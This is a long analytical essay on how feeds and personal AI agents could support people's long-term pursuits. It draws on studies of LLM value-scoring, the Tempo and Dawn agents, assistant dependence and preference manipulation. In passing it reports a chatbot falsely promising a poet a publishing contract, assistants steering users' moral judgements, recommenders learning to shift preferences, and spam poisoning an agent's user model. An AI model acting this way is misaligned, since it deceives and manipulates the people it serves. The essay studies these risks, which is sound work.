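Editors can recommend something because they think it is good, before anyone has clicked on it. In *Care and Scale*, a study of people who build music recommenders, Seaver (2021) explains that systems based on listening histories can't recommend a song nobody has played. An editor's choice could get a reserved place in the feed, or a ranking bonus until the platform has its own evidence.

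Choosing recommendations by hand takes a lot of work. Seaver tried The Yams, a Brooklyn company whose staff made playlists by hand and sent them by text message. About a week after the first exchange, he received 20 songs and a 250-word introduction. The company said it wasn't trying to grow, and it closed the service within a few years. Spotify, by comparison, had more than 356 million users and 70 million tracks when Seaver was writing.

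Commercial recommenders use human judgment more sparingly. At a company Seaver calls Whisper, a small team ran new algorithms on various artists to see whether the results made sense. A colleague of the team's manager said the job took "a Wikipedia kind of knowledge" of music, which Seaver distinguishes from good taste. A few people can check a system this way even though they could never make all its recommendations themselves. But the team also looked for errors in a database of artists' popularity, so human care can go into keeping a popularity measure accurate too.

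Public broadcasters have editors too, and they have duties besides making money. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* points out that many studies show recommenders amplifying some genres and creators while overlooking others, but give no guidance on what good curation would look like. A broadcaster's public remit could supply some of that guidance, for example by requiring coverage of minority languages or new composers.

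Editors are still a small group, often with similar educations, and they may choose what people like themselves admire. If managers judge them by audience figures to prevent this, the editors will have good reason to choose what is already popular. Managers would do better to check how many different kinds of people and pursuits the choices cover.

### Practitioners as judges

John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of a pleasure are people who know it well. Wolf considers a related theory that something is valuable if a sufficiently rational, perceptive and knowledgeable person would value it. She doubts that this explains what value is, since it's unclear why an imaginary person's approval should make anything valuable. But she allows that such a judge might still be a way to track value, which would be enough for ranking.

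A platform could ask people who have kept up astronomy for at least five years to rate a random sample of astronomy videos. Their average rating for each video would be its quality score, used only within astronomy. After 30 seconds, Ines gave up on the video about sketching a faint galaxy, but these judges could recognise its merit. The Music Lab results suggest that the platform should hide view counts and other judges' ratings until each judge has finished.

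This seems the most promising source of scores for someone like Ines, but a platform would have to test it. Experienced observers may have forgotten what confused them at first, so the platform should ask which video they would give to someone in her first month. People still observing after five years are also those the hobby already suited, so someone who left because the local club was unfriendly to women won't be among the judges. Ovadya and Thorburn's idea of looking for approval across divided groups could help if a hobby has rival camps, such as people who observe by eye and people who take photographs. And if the platform identified committed practitioners by follower count, it would be ranking by popularity again.

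### Language models and named values

A language model can score every candidate post, which no group of people could do. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) divides the judgment among researchers, users and a model. The researchers collected 145 values from six existing lists, including Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a study of Reddit communities. They dropped values that a model couldn't detect in a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged values that tended to occur together. This left 78 values, including "wisdom" and "adding humor".

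Users choose the values they want more or less of and give each a weight between −1 and 1. A model then rates how strongly each post on X expresses each chosen value, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The post's score is the weighted sum of these ratings, as in a value model.

Suppose Ines gives "knowledge, informativeness" a weight of 1 and "cheerful" a weight of 0.5. The post about Jupiter's moons gets 2 for knowledge and 0 for cheerfulness, so it scores 2. The gossip post gets 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. But a cheerful post claiming that Mars will look as big as the Moon tonight might get 2 and 1, so it would score 2.5 and rank first. Ines could prevent this by also choosing "accuracy", if she thought of it and the model caught the mistake.

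Kolluri and colleagues compared the model's ratings with people's for 12 of the values, using 30 posts for each. In 81.2 percent of cases, the model agreed with the human consensus on whether a value was present. Its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.45 points, while one person's ratings differed from the average of the others' by 0.61.

Next, 257 people re-ranked their own feeds for ten minutes, 44 of them with the full library. About 72 percent of the 44 asked for more knowledge and 55 percent for more wisdom. They gave "cheerful" an average weight of 0.47 and "wisdom" 0.33, although the margins of error overlap. People used the tool to ask for worthier content, but they also wanted their feeds to be pleasant.

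The published 2026 version of *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests a similar method on 4,562 posts. A language model rated each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values. Its ratings differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for an individual person. It did worse than individuals on three values: achievement, pleasure and novelty. In a separate experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed and had to pick the one ranked by a value that mattered to them. They were right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised feeds ranked by concern for nature every time, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by consideration for other people's feelings.

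This is good evidence that models can detect which values a post expresses, but weaker evidence that they can judge its quality, because a dull or mistaken post can express a love of learning as strongly as a brilliant one. To test whether a model can judge quality, researchers could check whether it picks the videos that beginners later learn the most from.

Both comparisons also reward the model for matching the average person. If four people see no wisdom in a post about fly-fishing and a fifth, who fishes, sees a great deal, the model does best by agreeing with the four. A better model might match the average even more closely, which would bring the score nearer to majority taste. In both studies, the model could only reorder posts that X had already selected, largely for predicted engagement.

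### Who is to say?

One objection to all of these methods is that somebody is imposing their own taste. Wolf takes this charge of elitism seriously and admits that her examples reflect "bourgeois American values". People have also often misjudged what is worthwhile. She imagines Bob Dylan's mother thinking he was wasting his time with a guitar, and Fred Astaire's father wishing his son would stop dancing and get a proper job. Even Tolstoy went through a period when he saw no value in his own novels.

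Wolf answers the question of who should say which projects are worthwhile with "No one in particular". No one, including philosophers, has special authority, so people should pool their experience, listen to those who disagree, and treat their conclusions as tentative. Which projects are worthwhile is still a meaningful question without a final authority. People ask it about their own lives, and some look back on a pursuit they once loved and find it empty.

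She says explicitly that she doesn't want to rank lives by how meaningful they are, so it would be unfair to treat this as a defence of worth scores.

People can debate what is worthwhile for years, but a feed has to rank 500 posts in a fraction of a second. A platform also applies one judgment of worth to a billion people, so a small prejudice against, say, speed-eating contests or reality television would affect far more people than any parent's opinion of the guitar. Wolf thinks there may be reasonable arguments on both sides about reality television.

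A platform that declines to judge worth isn't neutral either. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* argues that ranking by engagement already favours short-term, individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. It can also be condescending to assume that people who watch gossip wouldn't care for astronomy if someone introduced them to it properly. The charge of elitism is therefore strongest against a single hidden score that nobody can question, and much weaker if the platform publishes who the judges are and lets users choose different ones.

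### Ranking within pursuits

A platform can avoid the most contentious comparisons by ranking videos only within their subject, so astronomy videos are ranked against each other but not against gossip. In this invented example, people who know each subject well have scored its videos out of 100.

| Video | Judges | Score | Place within its subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding Jupiter's moons | Amateur astronomers | 62 | 1st |
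| Space photographs set to music | Amateur astronomers | 41 | 2nd |
| An actor's divorce, based on court records | Regular gossip readers | 88 | 1st |
| Rumours about the actor's new partner | Regular gossip readers | 70 | 2nd |

A single list would put both gossip videos on top, perhaps only because gossip readers give more generous marks. If Ines instead asks for four-fifths astronomy and one-fifth gossip, the platform can fill eight of her ten places with the best astronomy and two with the best gossip, so the gossip she sees improves too. She decides how much each subject matters to her, and the judges only rate videos within the subjects they know.

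Somebody still has to draw the boundaries between subjects, and astrologers might want their videos to count as astronomy. A small hobby may also have too few experienced judges to produce reliable scores. The method wouldn't completely satisfy Wolf either, because it would help the Tolstoy copyist find the best videos about copying Tolstoy.

It also doesn't help with someone who hasn't chosen a pursuit yet. The platform then has to select a few out of thousands, and a low minimum standard may be safer than a ranking. Wolf expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time really is valuable. A platform could choose at random from pursuits that have kept devoted followers for decades, whether they have ten thousand followers or ten million. This rule would include astronomy, woodworking and fly-fishing without comparing them. It would miss pursuits too new to have a history,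 as skateboarding once was, so the platform would need to keep some places for those.

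## Personal AI agents that look after a person's projects

Even a feed that ranked astronomy videos perfectly would have data only on what Ines does inside one app. It would have no record that she has borrowed binoculars, that her daughter goes to bed at eight or that she has a report due on Friday. A personal AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that works for one person across many apps and can carry out tasks. Researchers have begun to build agents designed to infer a person's long-term projects and help with them.

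| | Platform's feed | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Behaviour inside one app | Activity across apps, files and calendars, and what the person tells it |
| How it represents goals | Predicted reactions, sometimes with a list of interests or a written request | Statements about the person's aims, which she may be able to correct |
| What it may do | Select and order items | Set aside time, draft documents, look things up |
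| Who usually pays | Advertisers | The user, an employer or advertisers |

### From screenshots to strivings

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called striving co-creation. The term "striving" comes from the psychologist Robert Emmons and means a pursuit that someone keeps returning to and that outlasts any single project. The paper's Mac program, Tempo, uses screenshots to propose a person's strivings, which the person then corrects.

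Tempo starts with 12 questions about the person's roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities, but doesn't ask for goals. It then takes screenshots, and a language model describes them and groups the descriptions into four levels. For Ines, these might be:

1. An *operation* is something that happens on the screen, such as opening a page that shows when Jupiter rises.
2. An *action* is a group of operations with one immediate purpose. Checking the weather, a star map and her sister's plans might all belong to "arranging Saturday's observing".
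3. An *activity* is a recurring pattern of actions with a shared motive, such as learning to find the planets.
4. A *striving* is the long-term pursuit behind one or more activities, such as sharing the night sky with her daughter.

The same browsing would fit other strivings, such as keeping up with a colleague who owns a telescope, and more screenshots might never show which is right. So Ines can rewrite a striving, delete it, merge it with another or move an activity to a different one. Tempo keeps her changes when it next updates the list.

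Fourteen people used Tempo on their own computers for a week and then rated the strivings it had inferred in a lab session. Sapkota and colleagues required at least 500 processed screenshots per person, which they estimated was about an hour of active use. The median was 1,498, so by the same ratio Tempo often inferred a person's aims in life from only about three hours of activity.

Even so, participants rated 80 percent of its strivings positively for accuracy. A version without the four levels or the opening questions scored 79 percent, so neither feature did much for accuracy. The levels did make the whole set more representative. Participants rated, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether the set reflected what mattered to them and not just what they had happened to do. The full version averaged 0.57, which is better than the simplest version's 0.07 but still close to neutral.

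The levels also made mistakes easier to trace. Ninety-three percent of participants found the reasoning clear enough when they could follow it from strivings down to actions, compared with 43 percent when they saw only strivings and screenshots. The study included only one editing session, so it can't show whether corrections improve the strivings over time.

Some participants were astonished by how accurately Tempo described them, but their reaction is weak evidence that its inferences were right. People tend to see themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone (the Barnum effect), and several participants accepted flattering strivings without checking the evidence. A simple test would be to mix in a few strivings inferred for somebody else and see whether participants reject them.

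Being watched also changed what people did. One participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. This makes the record a less accurate description of an ordinary week, but it may be closer to how those people would like to live, and Tempo cannot distinguish their usual behavior from the behavior they aspire to.

The team also built a coach that uses the strivings. Shortly before a deadline, it pointed out to Sapkota that work was crowding out family and friends, and suggested a 15-minute call home before the usual late-night food order. A feed could not have made that suggestion, because doing so requires detecting a conflict between two parts of someone's life. But the team describes only Sapkota's own use of the coach, so nobody knows whether such suggestions help.

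### Inferring motives from patterns

An agent can also look for the reasons behind someone's habits. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to connect seemingly unrelated observations, and lets each one support several conclusions. If Daniel spends an hour comparing chisels online and then books a bench, he is probably preparing to work. If he compares chisels on five evenings while the plan for his box stays unopened, he may be putting it off. The system draws conclusions about each day, then looks for ones that recur or conflict across days.

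Nine people rated these conclusions alongside statements from an earlier system that mostly reports facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new conclusions scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's statements. They scored lower for accuracy, 1.30 compared with 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), but some loss of accuracy is to be expected when a system interprets facts as well as reporting them.

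Zhao and colleagues then built an agent, Dawn, that uses the conclusions to decide what help to offer. For a student writing a project report, an ordinary agent proposed an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched to social media when she was unsure what to do next, so it proposed dividing the report into small tasks with planned breaks. Twelve people rated 140 proposals from the two agents. They rated Dawn's proposals higher for meeting their underlying needs (4.60 out of 7, against 3.84 for the ordinary agent's) and gave both agents' proposals 4.87 for immediate usefulness. When the agents tried to carry out some of the proposals, they completed 72 percent of those, and people rated the quality slightly below neutral.

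Dawn made its most instructive mistake with a man who often cooked with friends. It noticed that cooking competed with his research and concluded that this was a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that this was a problem, though he briefly wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" Screenshots can show that two pursuits compete for time, but not which should take priority. An agent that made the same mistake with Ines might treat her Sunday gossip with her sister as a distraction from astronomy.

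A confident description of someone's character may also become part of how they see themselves. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, lists identity and meaning-making among the areas at risk. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study shared their conclusions with friends and asked for copies to keep. If an agent tells Ines after four days that she avoids difficult things, she may believe it for much longer than the evidence justifies.

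### Value collapse

Suppose an agent has correctly identified Ines's project and starts counting the nights she observes. In March she goes out four times with her daughter, for 90 minutes each time. In June she goes out 20 times, alone, for five minutes each time on the balcony. The count has risen fivefold, but her total observing time has fallen from six hours to less than two, and her daughter no longer takes part.

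*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "value collapse" for a drift from the many things a person cares about towards narrow goals that are easy to optimise. It proposes value-stewardship agents, which would help people clarify their values and would pursue short-term goals without eroding the other things they care about. If someone asked for help with healthy living, for example, such an agent might first find out that they want to enjoy being active, and only then start improving their blood-test results.

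One way to do this is to record a value as what a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice. The agent could ask Ines what makes a good evening of observing. She might say she pays attention to whether her daughter finds something by herself, and whether she notices a detail she missed last time. The agent could then check a plan for 20 short nights against her answers and find that it fails both. Because her idea of a good evening will change as she learns, the agent should ask again after she has spent more nights outside.

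There is some evidence that people can answer such questions. Edelman and colleagues describe interviews about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people began by wanting it to quote the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they considered things such as whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. The interviews were about advice to a stranger, however, and an agent that acts on someone's values for months has a harder task. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that approaches like theirs are still mostly theoretical, and they leave open how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

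### Free time without paid work

Tempo's strivings leaned towards paid work and study, partly because people do so much of both on computers. If AI took over most paid work, people would have more time for their own projects, but an agent that watches screens would lose much of its evidence about what they are trying to do.

Recessions give some idea of what people do when they lose working hours. *Time use during the great recession*, by Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, uses American time diaries from 2003 to 2010. It reports that leisure absorbed about half of the lost working hours, mostly as sleep and television, and home production such as housework absorbed about 30 percent. Blackman (2011), in *The Bulk of Foregone Market Work Time During the Recent Recession*, lists more detailed figures from an earlier draft. For every 40 lost hours, people spent 8 more hours on sleep, about 5 on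 television and 6 on "other leisure", which includes music, computer use, exercise and hobbies. About 5 more went to their own health care, education and civic activities, according to the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Did Time Use Change in the Recession* (2012).

Hobbies took up at most 6 of every 40 hours. People without jobs in a recession are often short of money and hope to return to work soon, so they may not want to start anything that takes years. People who could live comfortably without work for good might use their time differently.

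But the way people ordinarily spend their leisure doesn't suggest that it would. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans averaged 5.2 hours of leisure and sport a day in 2025, half of it watching television. Between 2015 and 2025, time spent socialising fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day, while time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37. An agent that inferred people's aims from these hours alone would make the same mistake as a feed that infers Ines's aims from her gossip clips.

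In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme, "post-instrumental" future, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Some projects would keep much of their point even then. Daniel can already buy a better table than he can make, but he still goes to the workshop. Projects that depend on being useful, such as writing a guide that an AI system could write better in a second, would lose more of their point.

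Bostrom also looks for purposes that would survive. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, a review of the book, mentions honouring the traditions of one's elders and the "gift of purpose", which a person receives when a friend needs them in particular to do something. Ines's daughter may want her mother to show her Jupiter, rather than a better-informed machine. An agent could help people find such purposes by passing on real requests, such as one from a newcomer at the workshop who wants Daniel to teach him. It must not invent them, as the chatbot did when it promised the poet in Guangdong a publishing contract.

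### When a project stops, or there isn't one

Suppose woodworking disappears from Daniel's computer for six weeks. Several explanations would look identical on the screen:

| What has happened | What would help |
|---|---|
| He is at the workshop every Saturday | Leaving him alone |
| He has finished his bookcase and is content | Closing the project |
| He can't get a joint to fit | A lesson, or someone to ask |
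| Overtime has taken his Saturdays | Keeping one Saturday a month free |
| He has lost interest | Ending the reminders |

As with a feed, the simplest remedy is for the agent to ask him once, at a quiet moment. If he doesn't answer, it should stop the reminders but keep his plans and notes so he can return without starting over.

Asking is especially important in a system like Tempo, which never changes a striving that the user has edited unless she tells it to. This rule stops the software from overruling Ines, but it could also keep a goal she wrote at 30 in force when she is 40. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask people to revisit stale strivings, or point out when their behaviour no longer fits them. The agent should raise a mismatch as a question, because it may mean that Ines has changed her mind or that she needs help.

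Some people have no project for an agent to look after. One of Tempo's participants could tell that a striving was wrong but didn't know what the right one was, and wanted the system to offer a few options. That would be easy to build, but it risks what Ji calls algorithmic compression, in which a person accepts a ready-made future before finding out what it involves. An agent could instead offer small trials, such as an evening with the astronomy club or a Saturday at the workshop, and ask afterwards which the person would like to repeat.

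An agent could also suggest no projects for a while. Someone who has just left a tiring job may need several months of sleep and television. An agent that always has a project ready gives people little chance to find out what they would do without suggestions.

### How often people hand over their judgement

Someone without a project may ask an assistant what she ought to care about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which people hand over such judgements. They used Anthropic's assistant Claude to rate 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025. One risk they measured is "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements to the assistant, so that its values could replace theirs. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns*.

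| Level | What the user does | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |

The severe cases are rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of them daily. In typical cases, the assistant declared a user's partner "toxic" or told the user what to put first in a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and seldom objected to them.

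These figures measure the risk of harm rather than harm itself. The researchers found no case in that week's sample in which someone's value judgements had demonstrably changed. But they could detect a change only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and people may not notice that their values have shifted. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

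In the study, between 8 and 10 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1 percent for software development. An agent that looks after someone's projects would deal with many personal questions. It would also work with the same person for months, whereas the study examined each conversation separately.

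User ratings won't correct the problem, because people gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to others. In a separate sample of rated conversations, approval fell below average only when there were signs that someone's values or actions had suffered. The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk of some kind rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the increase came from changes in the assistant, in its users or in which conversations people chose to rate.

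Under the study's scheme, an assistant carries no such risk if it helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. That is good advice for someone deciding whether to leave a partner, but it is incomplete for an aspirant like Ines, who can't clarify a love of astronomy she doesn't yet have. If she asks whether astronomy is worth her time, the assistant would do better to suggest an easy way to try it, perhaps describe what other people find in it, and let her decide.

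### Dependence

Sharma and colleagues also found signs of severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some users consulted Claude before almost every action, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Among conversations with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter involved people with no working support from family, friends or professionals.

Relying on a tool doesn't have to be harmful. The researchers give the example of someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, but has lost nothing that affects her ability to live by her values. Ines, however, wants to learn to find her way around the sky, so an agent that aimed her telescope every night would take the project away from her. The same agent could book the babysitter without doing so. It therefore needs to know which parts of a project she wants to do herself, and to offer less help with those parts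 as she improves.

### Privacy and the agent's maker

A record of someone's strivings is more revealing than any one screenshot, because it combines many days of behaviour into an account of their motives. Sapkota and colleagues think that future systems should protect it as carefully as a password. Tempo stores its data on the user's computer, deletes images that contain details such as card numbers, and lets people pause recording or exclude apps. But it still sends material to a language model in the cloud, and the controls people have to operate are of little use if they forget the program is running, as one participant did. Ines's sister would also appear in the screenshots whenever she and Ines exchanged messages, although she never agreed to take part.

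An outsider might also try to alter the record. Sapkota and colleagues cite earlier work in which spam emails changed a similar system's model of its user. A shop could send Ines messages to make her agent infer that she wants a more expensive telescope.

The agent's maker may have the same motive as the shop. University teams built Tempo and Dawn and had no advertising to sell. A company that sells advertising could use the same record to learn when Ines is discouraged, and a telescope retailer would pay well to reach her then. The best suggestion might be to borrow a telescope from the club, but that earns the company nothing. The company would also profit if Ines checked in often and started a new project as soon as the last one ended. Charging a subscription instead removes the advertiser, but the company still gains if Ines feels unable to manage without the agent.

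Edelman and colleagues propose that an intermediary negotiate on behalf of thousands of users and pay the agent's maker according to how much the users benefit by their own standards. For example, the maker might receive $3 a month for each user, and another $30 if the user reports after six months that her projects are going as she hoped. This would give the maker some reason to have its agent suggest the free telescope.

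It would also have an incentive to steer her towards projects that are easy to finish, since "see the Moon through binoculars" would earn the $30 more reliably than "learn the night sky". Edelman and colleagues' open questions include how to measure such benefits without inviting manipulation, and who should bear the risk when outcomes are uncertain. The intermediary could reduce the problem by collecting the reports itself, including from people who have stopped using the agent, and by asking whether the project was still the one they had wanted.

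## Is cultivating taste a form of manipulation?

Suppose a platform's engineers set out to make people love the cello. They could put cello videos near the top of the feed, repeat them until they felt familiar, point out which friends had liked them, and send a notification on a lonely evening. Engineers who wanted people to love gossip would use the same methods. If these methods are manipulative when the subject is gossip, it is hard to see why a nobler subject should make them acceptable.

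The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar complaint about advertisers in 1958. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) recounts how he compared their target to a man beset by demons who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and for chamber pots or orange squash the next. The man would still have cause to complain if the demons gave him a passion for better things.

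Whether the charge is fair depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Three cases help to compare their accounts:

- In an *announced course*, Ines reads the description of a 12-week introduction to astronomy and signs up, and the platform gives the course a share of her feed.
- In an *unannounced tilt*, the platform's designers think astronomy would do her good, so they raise its ranking in her feed without telling her.
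- In a *tilt she approves of later*, the designers do the same, tell her a year afterwards, and find that she is delighted.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. By this definition, putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulation, because it works through a bias that people don't notice. A nutrition label isn't manipulation, because it encourages people to slow down and think.

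The announced course is like the label, and the unannounced tilt is like the cafeteria. Ines probably wouldn't notice the tilt, just as few people in Chan and colleagues' Reddit experiment said that a post's position had influenced them. Her later approval doesn't make the tilt any less manipulative, because the influence was hidden while it was working. Her approval may still count in the designers' favour, since Susser and colleagues accept that the benefits of a manipulative act can outweigh its harm.

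On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. If "bypass" means avoiding a person's reasoning altogether, the account covers very little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, which probably don't work as well as people imagine. If it means using any non-rational influence, the account covers far too much, including dressing up for a job interview.

Taste makes this difficulty worse, because no argument can make anyone love the cello. A teacher plays a passage several times and points out where the key changes, and part of the effect comes from mere familiarity. On the broad reading, even the course Ines chose would manipulate her, and so would most music lessons. The account is therefore a poor guide to which ways of cultivating taste are acceptable.

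Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous keeps telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she goes there, until guilt makes her cancel her trip. The father conceals nothing. Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless about reasons, meaning that they try to influence someone without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to that person. In the later *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk dropped the word "careless" because it made manipulators sound lazy when many plan with great care, and now calls this the indifference view.

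On the indifference view, the tilt could be innocent and the course manipulative. Suppose the designers tilt Ines's feed towards videos that experienced astronomers picked to help beginners see what there is to enjoy. The designers care about giving her reasons, even though they don't tell her about the tilt. Suppose the team behind the announced course, however, picks whichever videos keep the most people watching to the end. Ines agreed to the course, but nobody checked whether the videos would show her anything worthwhile about astronomy. Ranking by predicted engagement has the same fault, whatever the videos are about.

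| Is it manipulation? | Announced course | Unannounced tilt | Tilt she approves of later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, unless the course uses hidden tactics | Yes, if it exploits a weakness | Yes, though possibly justified |
| Bypassing reason, read broadly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends on how the team chose the videos | Depends on how the designers chose the videos | Depends on how the designers chose the videos |

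On any of these accounts, a method can be manipulative even though astronomy is worth loving. The faults differ between the hidden-influence view and the indifference view, but a platform can avoid both by telling users what it is doing and choosing videos for what they reveal about the subject.

### Incentives without intentions

Definitions of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to a recommender, which has no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as use of the platform. The algorithm could easily end up with tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that such software manipulates in a looser sense. Another option is to hold the designers responsible if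 they didn't take enough care to prevent this. That seems more useful for feeds because designers can change them.

Incentives are easier to study than intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the four aspects of manipulation. A recommender has an incentive to change people if changing them would raise the score it is trained to maximise. For example, people with predictable habits are easier to keep engaged, so making someone more predictable can raise the score.

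Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why changes in users' preferences matter more as platforms plan further ahead. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement can gain by moving people towards those tastes, even if it loses some clicks at first and nobody at the company wants this to happen.

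### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that before a platform releases a new recommender, it should estimate how the recommender would shift people's preferences. As in CTRL-Rec, they represent a person's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, and multiply the two lists to get the item's value to the person. They train a network to infer each person's current tastes from their history, using records of what people saw and chose.

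The platform tests a new recommender in simulation. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts which one the person would choose, and the platform adds that choice to the person's history and repeats the process. Many such runs give a forecast of how people's tastes would develop.

The platform still has to judge whether the forecast is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good shift. They name a few "safe" shifts and measure how far the forecast departs from them. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the person saw random items, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The measure is:

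Distance = the sum, over chosen items, of (value to the person the recommender produces − value to the person after a safe shift)

Suppose the two numbers in Ines's list are her tastes for gossip and astronomy, and that random items would leave her at (0.6, 0.3). An engagement-based feed moves her to (0.9, 0.1) and shows her a pure gossip clip, (1, 0). The clip is worth 0.9 to her now and would have been worth 0.6 after random items, so it adds 0.3 to the distance. A feed that cultivates astronomy moves her to (0.4, 0.8) and shows her a pure astronomy video, (0, 1). The video is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.3 after random items, so it adds 0.5. By this measure, the astronomy feed is more suspicious, because the formula doesn't account for whether a change is good.

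Carroll and colleagues also use the measure in training. They reward the recommender for engagement, but also for choosing items that the person would have valued with their original tastes and with the tastes that random items would have produced. The recommender therefore scores badly if only the changed person likes what it shows. They tested this on simulated users:

| Whose tastes judge the chosen items | Trained for long-term engagement | Trained with the penalty |
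|---|---|---|
| The person at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The person at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The person after random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The second recommender was bound to do better on the total, because it was trained to optimise it. The penalty still worked, with a total of 15.52, when the researchers trained the recommender on the network's predictions rather than on the simulated users. That result is more encouraging, because a real platform would also have to rely on predictions. But engagement fell by 30 percent, which few companies would accept. The researchers also deliberately built a simulation that rewarded shifting users' tastes, so the results don't show how much real feeds shift them.

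The penalty would also apply to the astronomy course Ines signed up for. A platform could add the aim of the course to the list of safe shifts, though Carroll and colleagues expect any such list to be incomplete. The platform would then have to decide whether Ines's wishes before the course are enough to make a shift safe.

### Two versions of Ines

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person values them. In their framework, it can change, including in response to what the AI system does, whereas engineers usually assume it stays fixed.

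Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100. Suppose a system scores each one by Bob's preferences at the time he sees it, then adds up the scores. It breaks even on the second and gains from the third onwards, so its best policy by this measure is to convert him.

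Something similar can happen to Ines, an invented user who enjoys gossip at first ("earlier Ines") but may come to love astronomy ("later Ines"). The platform can give her one of three feeds for 12 months. The gossip feed leaves her as she is, while either of the others turns her into later Ines after the first month. The table shows how earlier Ines and later Ines would each score a whole year of each feed.

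| Feed | Earlier Ines | Later Ines | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | **6 a month, 72 in total** | 0 a month, 0 in total | 36 |
| Mixed | 5 a month, 60 in total | 5 a month, 60 in total | **60** |
| Astronomy | 0 a month, 0 in total | **8 a month, 96 in total** | 48 |

The gossip feed is best by Ines's earlier preferences, the astronomy feed by her later ones, and the mixed feed by the average of the two. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

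The average looks fair, but the result depends on the weights. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. In this example, the mixed feed scores highest when later Ines has between about 17 and 62 percent of the weight. Below that range the gossip feed scores highest, and above it the astronomy feed does. Somebody has to choose the weight, and later Ines will exist only if the platform, or something else, changes her.

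A recommender trained for long-term engagement would in effect avoid the choice by scoring each month according to Ines's preferences at the time. The astronomy feed would then score 0 in the first month and 8 in every later month. It would tie with gossip after four months, at 24 points each, and win 88 to 72 over the year. If the platform planned only one month ahead, it would pick gossip. But short-term planning doesn't prevent manipulation in general, because it can also encourage clickbait, which raises clicks today and reduces trust later.

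If we swapped the labels, so that Ines started out loving astronomy and ended up hooked on gossip, the numbers and the best policy would stay the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob, whose conversion can look desirable if someone attaches a different story to the same figures. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a change in preferences is an education or a corruption.

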